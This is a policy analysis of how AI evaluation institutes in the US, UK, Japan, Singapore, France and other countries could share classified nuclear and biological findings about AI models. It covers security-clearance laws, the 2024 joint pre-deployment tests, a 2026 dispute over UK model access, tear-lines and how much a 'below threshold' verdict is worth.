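
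### The network and its members

The international network of AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government. The AI Security Institute listed the same ten members in July 2026. Four of them belong to the Five Eyes, and the table covers the other six.

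| Member | Host of the institute | Kind of body | National clearance system | Security agreement with the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | European Commission | Regulator | Home governments investigate staff | Yes, but not for nuclear weapons data |
| France | Defence and security secretariat, with the economy ministry | Government, working with research bodies | Clearances at two levels, Secret and Très Secret | Yes |
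| Japan | Innovation Platform Agency (IPA) | Public agency outside the ministries | Two laws, for higher and lower levels of secrecy | Yes, for military information |
| Singapore | Nanyang Technological University | University | Government vetting; reach into the university not established | Yes, for military information |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | State-funded research institute | Official authorisation to handle secrets | Yes, for military information |
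| Kenya | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"Not established" leaves the question open. Kenya may well have a vetting system, and it may have an agreement that covers some American secrets.

Joining the network does not give anyone a clearance, but an institute whose staff cannot read classified reports can still be a useful partner in open work. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes a test that used public benchmarks to examine AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. Kenya contributed new tasks and tools, and translated test material.

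### Why removing one barrier leaves the others

The two governments need an agreement that covers the finding. Japan, South Korea and Singapore have promised to protect American military information, but an NNSA test of a commercial chatbot may not count as military. The United States has also signed memoranda with Japan and South Korea that promote the development of industry standards, according to *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a Japanese Cabinet Office plan for strengthening Japan's institute. But cooperation on standards does not require either side to protect the other's secrets.

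The recipient's government must also grant a security clearance to the person who will read the finding. Governments usually grant clearances only for jobs that involve secrets, so a civilian researcher can't get one just in case an American report arrives.

A researcher with clearance still needs an approved room to read a classified report, and acting on the report is harder than reading it. To repeat a classified test, the institute would also need the developer to install the model on an approved system.

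Even an institute with clearances and a secure room may be unable to share results with some of its staff because of their nationality. Under originator control, a recipient usually needs the originating country's permission to show classified information to a citizen of a third country, as well as to that country's government. An Indian researcher in Singapore might therefore need American approval that a Singaporean colleague would not.

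A partner institute must also show a need to know. American officials will ask what it would do with the finding, and an institute that mainly writes guidance for businesses may not have a good answer. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute similarly advises evaluators to start by identifying the decision a test will inform and who will make it.

Suppose Singapore wanted one of its evaluators to read a secret American finding on biological weapons. The two governments might first have to agree that their arrangement on military information covered the finding. Singapore could then clear the evaluator, and if the evaluator's university had no approved room, a ministry could lend one. If the evaluator was a foreign citizen, Singapore would have to ask the United States for permission or choose someone else. American officials could still decide that Singapore's health ministry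 needed the finding but its institute did not.

### A university and a security secretariat

Singapore's institute is part of a university's Digital Trust Centre. Japan's Cabinet Office groups it with the Canadian and South Korean institutes as ones that rely on open-source tools and the research community. This model is good for attracting specialists and improving methods that everyone can use, but it is poorly suited to classified work because academics build their careers on publishing and often work with colleagues and students from many countries.

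The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister, leads France's institute, INESIA, together with part of the economy ministry. The secretariat also sets the French rules for protecting secrets and includes the national cybersecurity agency. It already has cleared staff, secure rooms and a reason to ask about threats to the country.

But INESIA is a partnership, and some of its expertise is outside the secretariat, in members such as Inria, a computer science research institute, and the national measurement laboratory. If the Inria researcher who best understood a model had no clearance, the secretariat could receive an American finding about it but be unable to share it with that researcher. France does have an advantage over the other countries in the table because, like Britain, it has its own nuclear weapons scientists.

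South Korea's institute probably falls between these two. Its host is a large state-funded laboratory, so some employees may already have security clearances, but the people who test AI models would not automatically have them.

### Japan's clearance law

Japan has two laws on clearances. The older one, passed in 2013, protects secrets about defence, diplomacy, espionage and terrorism. It covers only highly sensitive information, as the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024) explains, so in 2024 parliament passed a second law for less sensitive secrets about economic security. The government wanted to bring its protection of information into line with that of Western countries, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026). The new law took effect on 16 May 2025.

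In Japan's agreements with other countries, the older law corresponds to Top Secret and Secret, and the new law to Confidential, according to *重要経済安保情報の保護及び活用に関する法律の概要* (2025), a summary by CISTEC, a Japanese centre that specialises in export controls. An American finding marked Secret would therefore require clearance under the older law. Someone a ministry has cleared under that law can also handle the ministry's information under the new law for five years, but a new-law clearance does not give access to Secret or Top Secret information.

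Whether Japan's new law covers a finding also depends on the finding's subject. The *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024), in Japanese Law Translation's English version, protects information about essential services, the supply chains for vital products, and efforts to defend them. A Confidential finding that a model could help attack Japan's power grid would fit this definition, but a finding that it could help someone make a virus fits less well and looks better suited to the older law's provisions on terrorism. Japan brought in the new law to widen access, but it may therefore make little difference to access to findings on weapons.

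Japan's law could still protect some technical information that allies supply. In 2025 the foreign ministry used it to protect a foreign government's information about quantum technology. The ministry could presumably do the same for an American report on AI, if the report concerned essential services or supply chains. The law also allows Japan to send its own protected information to a foreign government that takes equivalent precautions, which could help Japan offer something in return.

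### Does the law reach Japan's institute?

Twelve ministries and agencies take part in Japan's institute, J-AISI, and its council includes the National Security Secretariat, the police and the Defence Ministry (J-AISI, 2026). These bodies can handle secrets, but a separate secretariat does the institute's daily work. It sits inside IPA, a public agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. People who join the secretariat become IPA employees, according to the institute's recruitment guide, *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (J-AISI, 2025).

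The new law gives ministries and certain other state bodies direct access to protected information. IPA does not appear to be one of these bodies, so its staff would probably have to use the route for an "eligible contractor", an outside organisation that a ministry has approved to receive such information.

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *重要経済安保情報保護活用法の運用に関するガイドライン（適合事業者編）* (2025), the official guideline for contractors, lets an organisation apply for this status only after a ministry has decided that the organisation needs particular information. Until then, the organisation can only prepare. Once a ministry makes contact, the organisation has to show that no foreign interest owns or influences it, appoint people to protect the information, train its workers and set up a secure area. The guideline recommends a windowless room. Any computer holding the information must be offline and restricted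 to approved users. Normally, the ministry assesses individual workers only after it has certified the organisation and signed a contract.

Under the guideline, a contractor's subsidiary or partner can read the information in the contractor's secure area instead of building its own. The subsidiary or partner still needs its own certification, and its workers still need clearances. Sharing a secure area would therefore only spare IPA from building one.

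J-AISI's flexible staffing creates another difficulty. In December 2025 it had 35 staff, 20 of them full time. Companies can lend it specialists for two or three days a week. Full-time secondees return to their companies one day a month to report and find out what their employers need. The institute's director is also a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo. These arrangements bring in people a public agency might otherwise be unable to hire, but they would need careful limits if those people also saw secrets. The contractor rules cover temporary agency workers and presumably secondees under IPA's direction, but not university teachers or other advisers whom the contractor neither employs nor directs. Those advisers' own organisations would need certification.

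The first official figures suggest that this route was barely in use by the end of 2025. The summary report from Japan's Cabinet Office, *「重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定の状況に関する報告」の概要* (2026), shows that ministries completed 18 assessments and certified no contractors between 16 May and 31 December 2025. All 18 people passed. The full report, *重要経済安保情報の指定及びその解除、適性評価の実施並びに適合事業者の認定の状況に関する報告* (2026), shows that 17 of them worked for the Cabinet Office and one for the land ministry.

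More clearances were pending, as eleven government bodies had asked for background investigations of 217 officials, including 68 at the nuclear regulator and 58 at the economy ministry, which oversees IPA. Few assessments had been completed, partly because the system was new. Until 14 May 2026, ministries could also let chosen officials handle the information without a clearance, so they had less reason to hurry. This exemption did not cover contractors' employees. Outside advisers asked the government to examine why it had certified no contractors, including whether ministries had any information they wanted to share and whether the requirements were too burdensome.

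These figures cover only the new law and stop at the end of 2025. Some people at J-AISI may have clearances under the older law, and a ministry may have certified IPA since then.

The government wants the institute to do more security work. Its April 2026 plan would use the clearance system to manage information, but does not specify which law or which staff. A roadmap through fiscal year 2028 includes tests of whether models can help make chemical or biological weapons. These tests would give the institute a much stronger case for needing American findings.

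In the same plan, the Cabinet Office judged that J-AISI lacked the money and people to build its own evaluation tools or run evaluations, and had mostly produced guides for companies. The institute had not examined models for hidden back doors or deliberate malfunctions. In December 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for a staff of about 200, to match Britain's institute. The plan aims for 60 in the first year and 100 by fiscal 2028.

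The most practical solution for now may be to rely on the officials whom ministries are lending to J-AISI. The plan provisionally asked for 13, including three to work on AI security and national security. An official who also kept a ministry post could perhaps get a clearance through the ministry and read the American finding there. But they couldn't discuss it with uncleared colleagues at IPA, who might be the only people able to judge the quality of the test.

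### Vetting and recruitment

Britain and the United States have much older clearance systems, but these also exclude many of the people an AI institute might want. The table shows the main clearance levels relevant to AI testing.

| Clearance | What it allows | Usual citizenship or residence rule |
|---|---|---|
| US Energy Department, L | Confidential Restricted Data and Secret national security information | US citizenship |
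| US Energy Department, Q | Restricted Data and national security information up to Top Secret | US citizenship |
| UK counter-terrorist check | Work in sensitive places or posts, but no regular access to Secret material | About three years in the UK |
| UK security check | Regular access to Secret material | About five years in the UK |
| UK developed vetting | Regular access to Top Secret material | About ten years in the UK |

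The United States can give a foreign citizen limited access to classified information if there is a compelling reason. That person may see only what the United States could release to their own country, and investigators must be able to check the person's previous ten years. British departments have some discretion over residence requirements, which exist mainly to give investigators enough history to check.

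Vetting can also take longer than the time between major model releases. In early 2025, American Top Secret cases typically took around eight months from start to finish. A researcher who applied when a model came out might not be cleared until its developer had replaced it. Japan's guideline warns that nobody can predict how long an assessment will take, so an employer that makes a job depend on one could leave the applicant waiting indefinitely.

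UK AISI has tried not to exclude foreign specialists. In its 2025 job notices, it required a basic government background check and strongly preferred people who could pass the counter-terrorist check, with stricter vetting for some posts. It also encouraged applications from people who did not meet the usual civil service nationality rules. A full member of its research staff may therefore be unable to read an American report marked Secret.

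This seems a sensible compromise. Japan's Cabinet Office noted that the British institute had recruited a university professor and former employees of Google and OpenAI. If every post required developed vetting, a talented researcher who had recently moved to London would have to wait years or work for a company instead. J-AISI's recruitment guide lists English, knowledge of AI and an understanding of security, but does not mention a clearance. That lets the institute recruit widely while most of its work is open. J-AISI would have to change this approach, at least for some posts, before it could receive secrets.

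Vetting may put off citizens too. Japan's investigators ask about debt, drinking, drug use, mental illness and criminal records, as well as the nationalities of close relatives. Kyodo's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* reports critics' concerns that these checks could invade privacy. Officials can refuse, and in 2025 three did, while two others withdrew their consent. The nuclear regulator then mistakenly gave the Cabinet Office personal details of people who had refused. Five is a small number compared with the 217 requests, but AI researchers with plenty of other job offers may be less willing than civil servants to accept such questions.

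An institute can limit these burdens by clearing only a small group, but that group may be unable to tell the people designing the tests why a particular danger matters. In a 60-person institute with three cleared staff, the other 57 would have to accept instructions without seeing the reasons for them.

### Is it fair to exclude exposed countries?

A biological weapon could harm people in countries without access to American secrets. An outbreak could spread to Kenya wherever it began, and someone there could download an open-weight model as easily as someone in London. Clearance rules don't account for this exposure, so they might let a French security official read a finding but exclude a Kenyan virologist who could make better use of it.

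Excluded countries also have reason to want the evidence behind an American assessment, because many of the models are American products and the U.S. government has an interest in their success abroad. NIST (2026) stated that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network. Such advocacy is normal for a government agency, but it makes it harder for other members to treat CAISI as a neutral judge.

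One argument for restricting access is that a leaked finding could help attackers. If the finding drew on intelligence, the leak could also expose its source, and every country would lose the warnings that source provided. Even Canada's institute, which has argued for maximum transparency in AI evaluation, would withhold sensitive test data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, according to the AI Security Institute.

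A country can also be exposed to a danger without being able to use the evidence about it. Kenya's health ministry could respond to a warning alone by improving disease surveillance or checking its stocks of protective equipment. An AI institute would need more than the warning to check the result, which is a reason to give some of its evaluators access rather than to distribute the evidence widely.

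The argument for restricting weapon designs and detailed biological plans is very strong, and no plausible idea of fairness requires a government to share instructions for mass killing. The argument for restricting a general warning that a model has become dangerous is much weaker, because a country can use the warning without learning how to cause the harm. If Kenya does not receive the warning merely because it has never arranged to exchange secrets with the government that tested the model, people in Kenya bear a risk that the rules do little to reduce.

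## What have governments shared in practice?

Governments have openly shared testing methods and unclassified results, and Britain has had early access to American models. No AI institute is publicly known to have given another a classified nuclear or biological finding. Britain could also easily lose its early access. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, then reversed course in October.

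### The 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

In April 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on testing advanced AI models. According to the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the two countries would share technical research and information about the capabilities and risks of AI models. Their institutes intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model and to explore exchanging staff. The announcement mentions national security in general terms, but not classified information or nuclear or biological weapons.

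Within about two months, UK AISI had shared test results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called. The results were for a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which UK AISI tested before Anthropic released the model in June 2024. But these findings went from Britain to the United States, and there is no sign that they were classified.

That autumn the institutes went beyond the planned test on a public model and examined two models before release. They published overviews of both exercises, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, along with technical reports. The Sonnet exercise covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards. The o1 exercise covered the same subjects except safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

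MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes the institutes describing the Sonnet exercise as "separate but complementary tests", so "joint" slightly overstated it. Each institute could test the same model with its own questions and then compare findings. This would also suit secret testing, because neither side has to hand over its questions.

MLex noted that the published biology results for Sonnet came only from the American institute. UK AISI either had no biology results for that model or kept them out of the public report. If it withheld them, American officials may have seen British findings that the public has not. The American institute tested practical research tasks, such as interpreting DNA and protein sequences. These tasks measured useful scientific skills, but not whether a model would help someone make a weapon. The scores are also out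 of date, since models overtook virologists on harder laboratory questions in 2025.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that either exercise used classified questions or a secure facility, and neither covered nuclear weapons. In roughly the same months that the American government worked with Britain on these open tests of Anthropic's models, NNSA was separately testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment. As far as outsiders can tell, the secret tests did not include Britain. On 20 November, the day after the Sonnet results came out, US AISI announced the TRAINS taskforce, whose listed members were all American.

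The Sonnet report also shows the value of early access. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), and the institutes published their results four weeks later. A foreign government relying on the public report would have learned of any danger only after people had been using the model for four weeks.

### The network's joint exercises

The international network of AI institutes has run at least three joint testing exercises. It held two in November 2024 and February 2025, then a larger one on AI agents. UK AISI lists participants in the agent exercise from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. The United States belongs to the network but is not on the list, which may be incomplete.

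Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Britain led the work on hacking. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two public sets of hacking challenges on two open models, and each varied different settings, such as how many attempts the agent could make. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the transcripts. UK AISI's account mentions no nuclear or biological test in any of the three exercises.

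The participants cared more about how to run a test than about the scores, and they did not name the models in their public account. On the hacking challenges, software faults affected 13% to 40% of the tasks the agents failed. In the other part of the exercise, two AI models graded the agents. One disagreed with human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. An ally that received only a total score from a classified test could not tell whether the model lacked an ability, the software had broken, or the grader had made mistakes.

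The institutes found these problems by reading the full transcripts, which is easy when the tasks come from a public benchmark. In a biological test, a government would probably guard the transcripts most closely, so the network's method would be hard to apply to biological testing, where allies most need it.

### The American review in autumn 2026

The autumn dispute followed several months in which the White House took more control over who could use new models. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the British government asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quoted a source who had told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. The restrictions were temporary, but in July Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to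 frontier AI* that the administration was also dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to UK AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received the model. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". According to Stan, the company added that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones.

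Three more models followed on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations the same day. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the second blow to the institute that month.

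The evidence for the request is fairly good. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the report. The administration official said that reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy was either fairly new or looser in earlier years, because UK AISI had typically tested models before release and had tested two alongside its American counterpart in 2024.

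An American review can easily use up the time available before a model's release, even if it doesn't shut Britain out. If a developer gave the US government a model 30 days before release and American testers took 20 days, UK AISI would have ten days left. By its own estimates, that is about enough for a round of automated tests, but not for full red-teaming or a study of how much the model helps people. If the Americans took all 30 days, the institute couldn't start testing until the model was released.

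Once a model is on general release, UK AISI can still test the public version as any customer could. If it tested only then, it would lose the chance to get dangers fixed before release. It would also need the developer's help to test a version without safeguards. The institute could not get access to Mythos 5.1 by opening an account, because Anthropic gave the model only to approved partners.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. The public evidence for the reversal is weaker than for the original request. Later articles mostly repeat the Telegraph, and The Straits Times reported that representatives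 for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. In practice, the gap was longer for at least one model, because UK AISI had already missed Mythos 5.1, which came out 40 days before the Telegraph's story. It is unclear whether the institute has since tested that model.

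Press accounts differ on whether the White House "asked" or "ordered" the companies to withhold their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that changing this would require legislation. Even a request from Washington is therefore enough to stop British testing if the company agrees to it. Writing in November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri treated access as restored but thought the institute could no longer take it for granted.

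### Why model access affects the need for secrets

A company can let UK AISI test a model without governments exchanging secrets, but sharing a classified finding requires the consent of the government that produced it. The September request was about models, and there is no sign in the press reports that it changed any agreement on sharing secrets.

But losing access to a model can make a foreign institute much more dependent on secret findings. Suppose an American company is about to release a model that might help with biological weapons. If UK AISI has the model, it can run its own tests, grade the answers, and warn the developer. It owns the result, subject to any confidentiality promises it has made to the company, and the British government can discuss it with Canada without permission from Washington. If UK AISI doesn't have the model, its best hope is to get a result from an American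 agency. The US may classify that result, share it without the questions or transcripts, and limit how Britain can use it.

Losing access to the model would also matter for nuclear risk, because Britain's nuclear weapons scientists would have no answers from it to evaluate and so could not independently check an American verdict.

British testers would also have less to offer in return, because an institute that sees models only after release would have fewer results that American agencies lack.

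American officials could have reduced the effect on Britain in September by sending it their own test results while they held the models back, but none of the press reports mentions such an offer. The stated aim, to secure American systems before partners received the models, concerned hacking. But the request covered whole models, so it would also have delayed any biological tests that UK AISI wanted to run on them.

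A temporary delay may not be serious if American testers find a major danger and warn London, since a short warning might do more good than ten days of hurried British testing. But the Americans could miss the danger or choose not to pass on a warning, and UK AISI was useful in 2024 partly because it did not test exactly the same things they did.

### Canada and the other middle powers

Britain was already building links with other countries before the September dispute. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Interest grew after UK AISI showed that Anthropic's Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), another Reuters story. Kendall said many countries wanted to "learn some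 of the lessons" from the institute's work. The concrete promise was a guide to best practice in evaluating models, for the network's July meeting. Such a guide contains methods, which any institute can use without a clearance.

Kendall also insisted that these links should not be seen as weakening the relationship with the United States. Britain would find it hard to replace that relationship, because most of the models that UK AISI wants to test early come from American companies.

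The Cabinet Office announced the renewed partnership with Canada on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported the American reversal. The partnership builds on an agreement from May 2024. The table compares its wording with that of the US–UK memorandum from spring 2024.

| Subject | US–UK memorandum, April 2024 | UK–Canada partnership, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and capabilities | "sharing vital information about the capabilities and risks associated with AI models and systems" | "sharing of information on frontier AI risks and capabilities" |
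| Testing together | At least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model | Exploring "coordinated evaluation activities" |
| Staff | Exploring exchanges between the institutes | Exploring exchanges |
| Sensitive information | No channel mentioned | "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting" |

The main promises in the two texts are very similar. The newer one adds an acknowledgement that some information is too sensitive for ordinary contact between institutes. It contains a weaker commitment on testing, since the countries promised only to explore coordinated evaluations. They committed more firmly to setting up "regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities, emerging risks, evaluation methodologies and best practice".

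These exchanges could become quite useful for biology. UK AISI could tell Canadian officials what it found in its tests, and a Canadian evaluator on secondment in London could learn how the British tests work. The exchanges would help less with nuclear weapons, because neither institute can supply the expert judgement the other lacks.

The partnership also does little to protect either country from another American restriction. If Washington kept an unreleased model from both institutes, they could not evaluate it together. They could still test open-weight models after release, which may be the most dependable form of cooperation between middle powers.

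### What the missing record can tell us

The public record contains a British test result that went to an American institute, two joint exercises with published reports, and open exercises by the wider network. UK AISI has also said in general terms that it shares chemical and biological findings with allies. But no government or institute appears to have publicly confirmed that one AI institute has passed a classified nuclear or biological finding to another.

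This is weak evidence that no such transfer has taken place. The people involved would have a duty to keep the results secret, and perhaps even the fact that they had received them. The finding might also go from one intelligence agency to another and reach an evaluator in a private briefing, leaving no public trace.

The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no secret transfer has happened. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that at least one has happened, and that any such transfer would have a 10% chance of becoming public. Finding no public record should lower their estimate only to about 47% (0.45 divided by 0.95). The lack of an announcement is much stronger evidence against open cooperation. If the network had run an unclassified biological test together, there might be a 90% chance that it would have said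 so, and finding no announcement would then reduce a 50% estimate to about 9%.

The United States and Britain do not seem to have announced a channel for their AI institutes to share classified results, which is some evidence that they don't have one. Governments like to advertise close partnerships, and they can announce that a channel exists without revealing what passes through it, as Britain and Canada did in October. Still, the United States and Britain may have a good arrangement that they prefer not to discuss, or they may handle such findings case by case through defence and intelligence officials.

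The legal restrictions are a better reason to doubt that nuclear findings have been shared than the lack of a public record. The law is more permissive for biological findings, so it is harder to guess whether those have been shared. In 2024 the institutes published their joint results within weeks of a model's release, but officials paused CAISI's public reports in June 2026, so even an unclassified exchange with Britain could now go unnoticed.

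## How can a finding be shared without sharing the secret?

An agency can give an ally the useful part of a secret finding by sending a shortened report, a one-word verdict, or an unclassified test that produces similar results. It can also bring the ally's staff into its own secure facility. Shortened reports and verdicts are quick, but the ally has to take them on trust. An ally that wants to check a result usually needs cleared staff or months of joint preparation. A verdict that a model is safe has limited value unless the ally knows how often the test misses a dangerous model.

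### Tear-lines

*Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out how American intelligence agencies should write a tear-line, the less classified version of a secret report. The tear-line must give the substance of the report and match its facts and judgements. The writer may leave out anything that identifies a source, as well as information that another government supplied under restrictions.

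An agency that wants a tear-line has to say who will read it and why, and the agency that wrote the report must approve the final text. The directive generally allows seven days for a routine request and 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or the United States. The 24-hour deadline does not cover a threat to an ally alone. Sharing the tear-line with a foreign government also requires the usual disclosure approvals.

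The directive covers intelligence agencies, so it fits an assessment of a hostile group better than a test report from NNSA or CAISI. Those two bodies could still write tear-lines. In one about a biological test, they might tell an ally that an unreleased model gives trained biologists much more help than earlier models did, and that the testers had removed its safeguards. They would leave out the questions, the model's answers and any intelligence behind the choice of scenario.

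A shortened report can mislead if the writer cuts the caveats along with the secrets. The directive requires tear-lines for unevaluated warnings about threats inside the United States to indicate how credible the source is, and agencies must tell recipients if that assessment changes. An ally reading about an AI test similarly needs to know how reliable the test was, including whether software faults might have lowered the model's score.

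### A missile that allies were slow to believe in

The United States spent years trying to convince its allies that Russia had built a banned missile, while protecting the intelligence that proved it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated the treaty. The announcement gave no details of the missile and cited no evidence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States did not release the missile's Russian name, 9M729, until late 2017.

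ODNI gave a fuller explanation in November 2018, in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*. Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Either test could look legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range. In December, NATO's foreign ministers supported the American finding, according to NATO (2019).

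Secrecy helped protect how the United States had detected the violation. Coats said Russia had kept demanding more information to work this out, and even his fuller account did not explain it. But releasing a detail also helped, because Russia admitted that the missile existed only after the United States published its name.

Withholding detail slowed the effort to persuade allies. Kubiak (2018) writes in *The INF Treaty* that some European governments did not at first find the American evidence compelling enough, and that Washington needed more than three years to persuade its NATO allies. A month before Coats gave his explanation, President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty, which lapsed in August 2019. Missing detail was probably not the only cause of the delay, since Kubiak also describes disagreements among the allies about how to deal with Russia. American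 officials may also have told the allies more in private than they said in public.

Around the time of Coats's briefing, the Dutch government said it had independently confirmed the violation. An AI institute with its own access to a model could confirm an American biological finding in the same way. Without that access, it might need much persuading, and three years is far too long when developers replace their models every few months.

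### A verdict and nothing else

Britain and Norway have built a device that can check a secret object without revealing its details. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain may not help Norway learn how to make a nuclear weapon. But a future disarmament treaty might need Norwegian inspectors to confirm that a sealed container held part of a British warhead. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes the device, which the two countries call an information barrier. It measures radiation from the container, compares it with an agreed standard, shows a green or red light, and then deletes the measurements.

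A coloured light is convincing only if both sides trust the device that produces it, so Norway and the United Kingdom designed the device together from standard parts that inspectors could check. By 2015 it could show whether plutonium met an agreed definition of weapons grade without revealing the plutonium's exact composition. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the two countries tried the device on real plutonium in Scotland, improved its accuracy, and then tested it on internationally recognised samples. These tests let them estimate how often it would wrongly pass or fail an object in the laboratory. They were still working out how to interpret its results for an unknown object in the field.

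NNSA could tell an ally only whether a model was above or below a danger threshold. This would be fast once the test was finished, because NNSA would need to clear only one sentence for release, perhaps with the developer's agreement. The ally could also help design the procedure without seeing any questions, by agreeing with NNSA on how many to ask, whether to remove the model's safeguards, how many attempts to allow and how to check the marking.

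Measuring how often the test was wrong would be harder. The British and Norwegian scientists had plutonium samples of known composition, but NNSA presumably has no AI models that it knows to be dangerous. It could train a model on nuclear secrets and see whether the test flagged it, but it would have to guard that model as closely as the secrets.

### How much "below threshold" is worth

Suppose an ally thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and NNSA then reports that the model is below the threshold. Suppose also that the test flags 90% of dangerous models (its detection rate) and 10% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

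Among 1,000 models like this one, about 200 would be dangerous, and the test would miss 20 of them. It would correctly place 720 of the 800 harmless models below the threshold. In total, 740 models would get the verdict "below threshold", and 20 of those would be dangerous. An ally that receives this verdict should therefore lower its estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 2.7%.

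In general, if *p* is the starting belief, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the new belief is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

Suppose NNSA sends the same verdict without the detection rate. The ally's experts think the rate could be anywhere from 40% to 95%, because they don't know how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers out of the model. The false-alarm rate in the table stays at 10%.

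| Detection rate | Dangerous models below threshold, out of 200 | Harmless models below threshold, out of 800 | Chance that a model below threshold is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| 90% | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| 70% | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| 40% | 120 | 720 | 14.3% |

The ally's new belief could therefore be anywhere between 1.4% and 14.3%. If it considers every detection rate in the range equally likely, it should use the average of 67.5%, which gives 8.3%. That is three times the figure it would have reached had it known the rate was 90%. A health ministry might reasonably stop worrying at 3% but order more tests at 8%. At the extreme, if the test flags dangerous models no more often than harmless ones, the ally learns nothing from the verdict and its belief should stay at 20%.

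The false-alarm rate makes little difference when the verdict is reassuring. With a detection rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 30% instead of 10% would raise the ally's updated belief only from 2.7% to 3.4%. The rate matters much more when the verdict is "above threshold", which raises the ally's belief from 20% to 69% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, but only to 43% if it is 30%. Since the ally doesn't know in advance which verdict it will get, it should ask for both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

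NNSA could probably release rough estimates of these error rates more easily than test questions, because the rates reveal nothing about weapon design. Officials might still hesitate to admit that a test often misses dangerous models. The ally would also want to know what the threshold means, since a model "below" it could be useless to a weapons programme or just short of alarming.

### Risk indicators and substitute tests

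The set of warning signs that NNSA wrote for Anthropic is the best public example of a controlled but unclassified list. An allied institute could use such a list to check a company's filter, but not to judge how well a model answers. NNSA would have to confirm that the list contained no secrets and approve each new group of recipients.

A list like this goes out of date as models and threats change. It also becomes harder to protect as more people receive it, and an attacker who got hold of it would know what to avoid typing.

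An unclassified substitute test would give the ally more. NNSA would write the questions, then run both this test and its secret one on the same models. If models that did well on one also did well on the other, NNSA could work out which score on the open test corresponded to the danger threshold on the secret one. The ally would receive the open questions, the marking guide and that score. It could then test each new model itself, without clearances or another request to Washington.

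No government appears to have published a test calibrated in this way. NNSA came closest when it checked the labels on Anthropic's invented prompts, but those prompts tested a filter rather than a model's knowledge.

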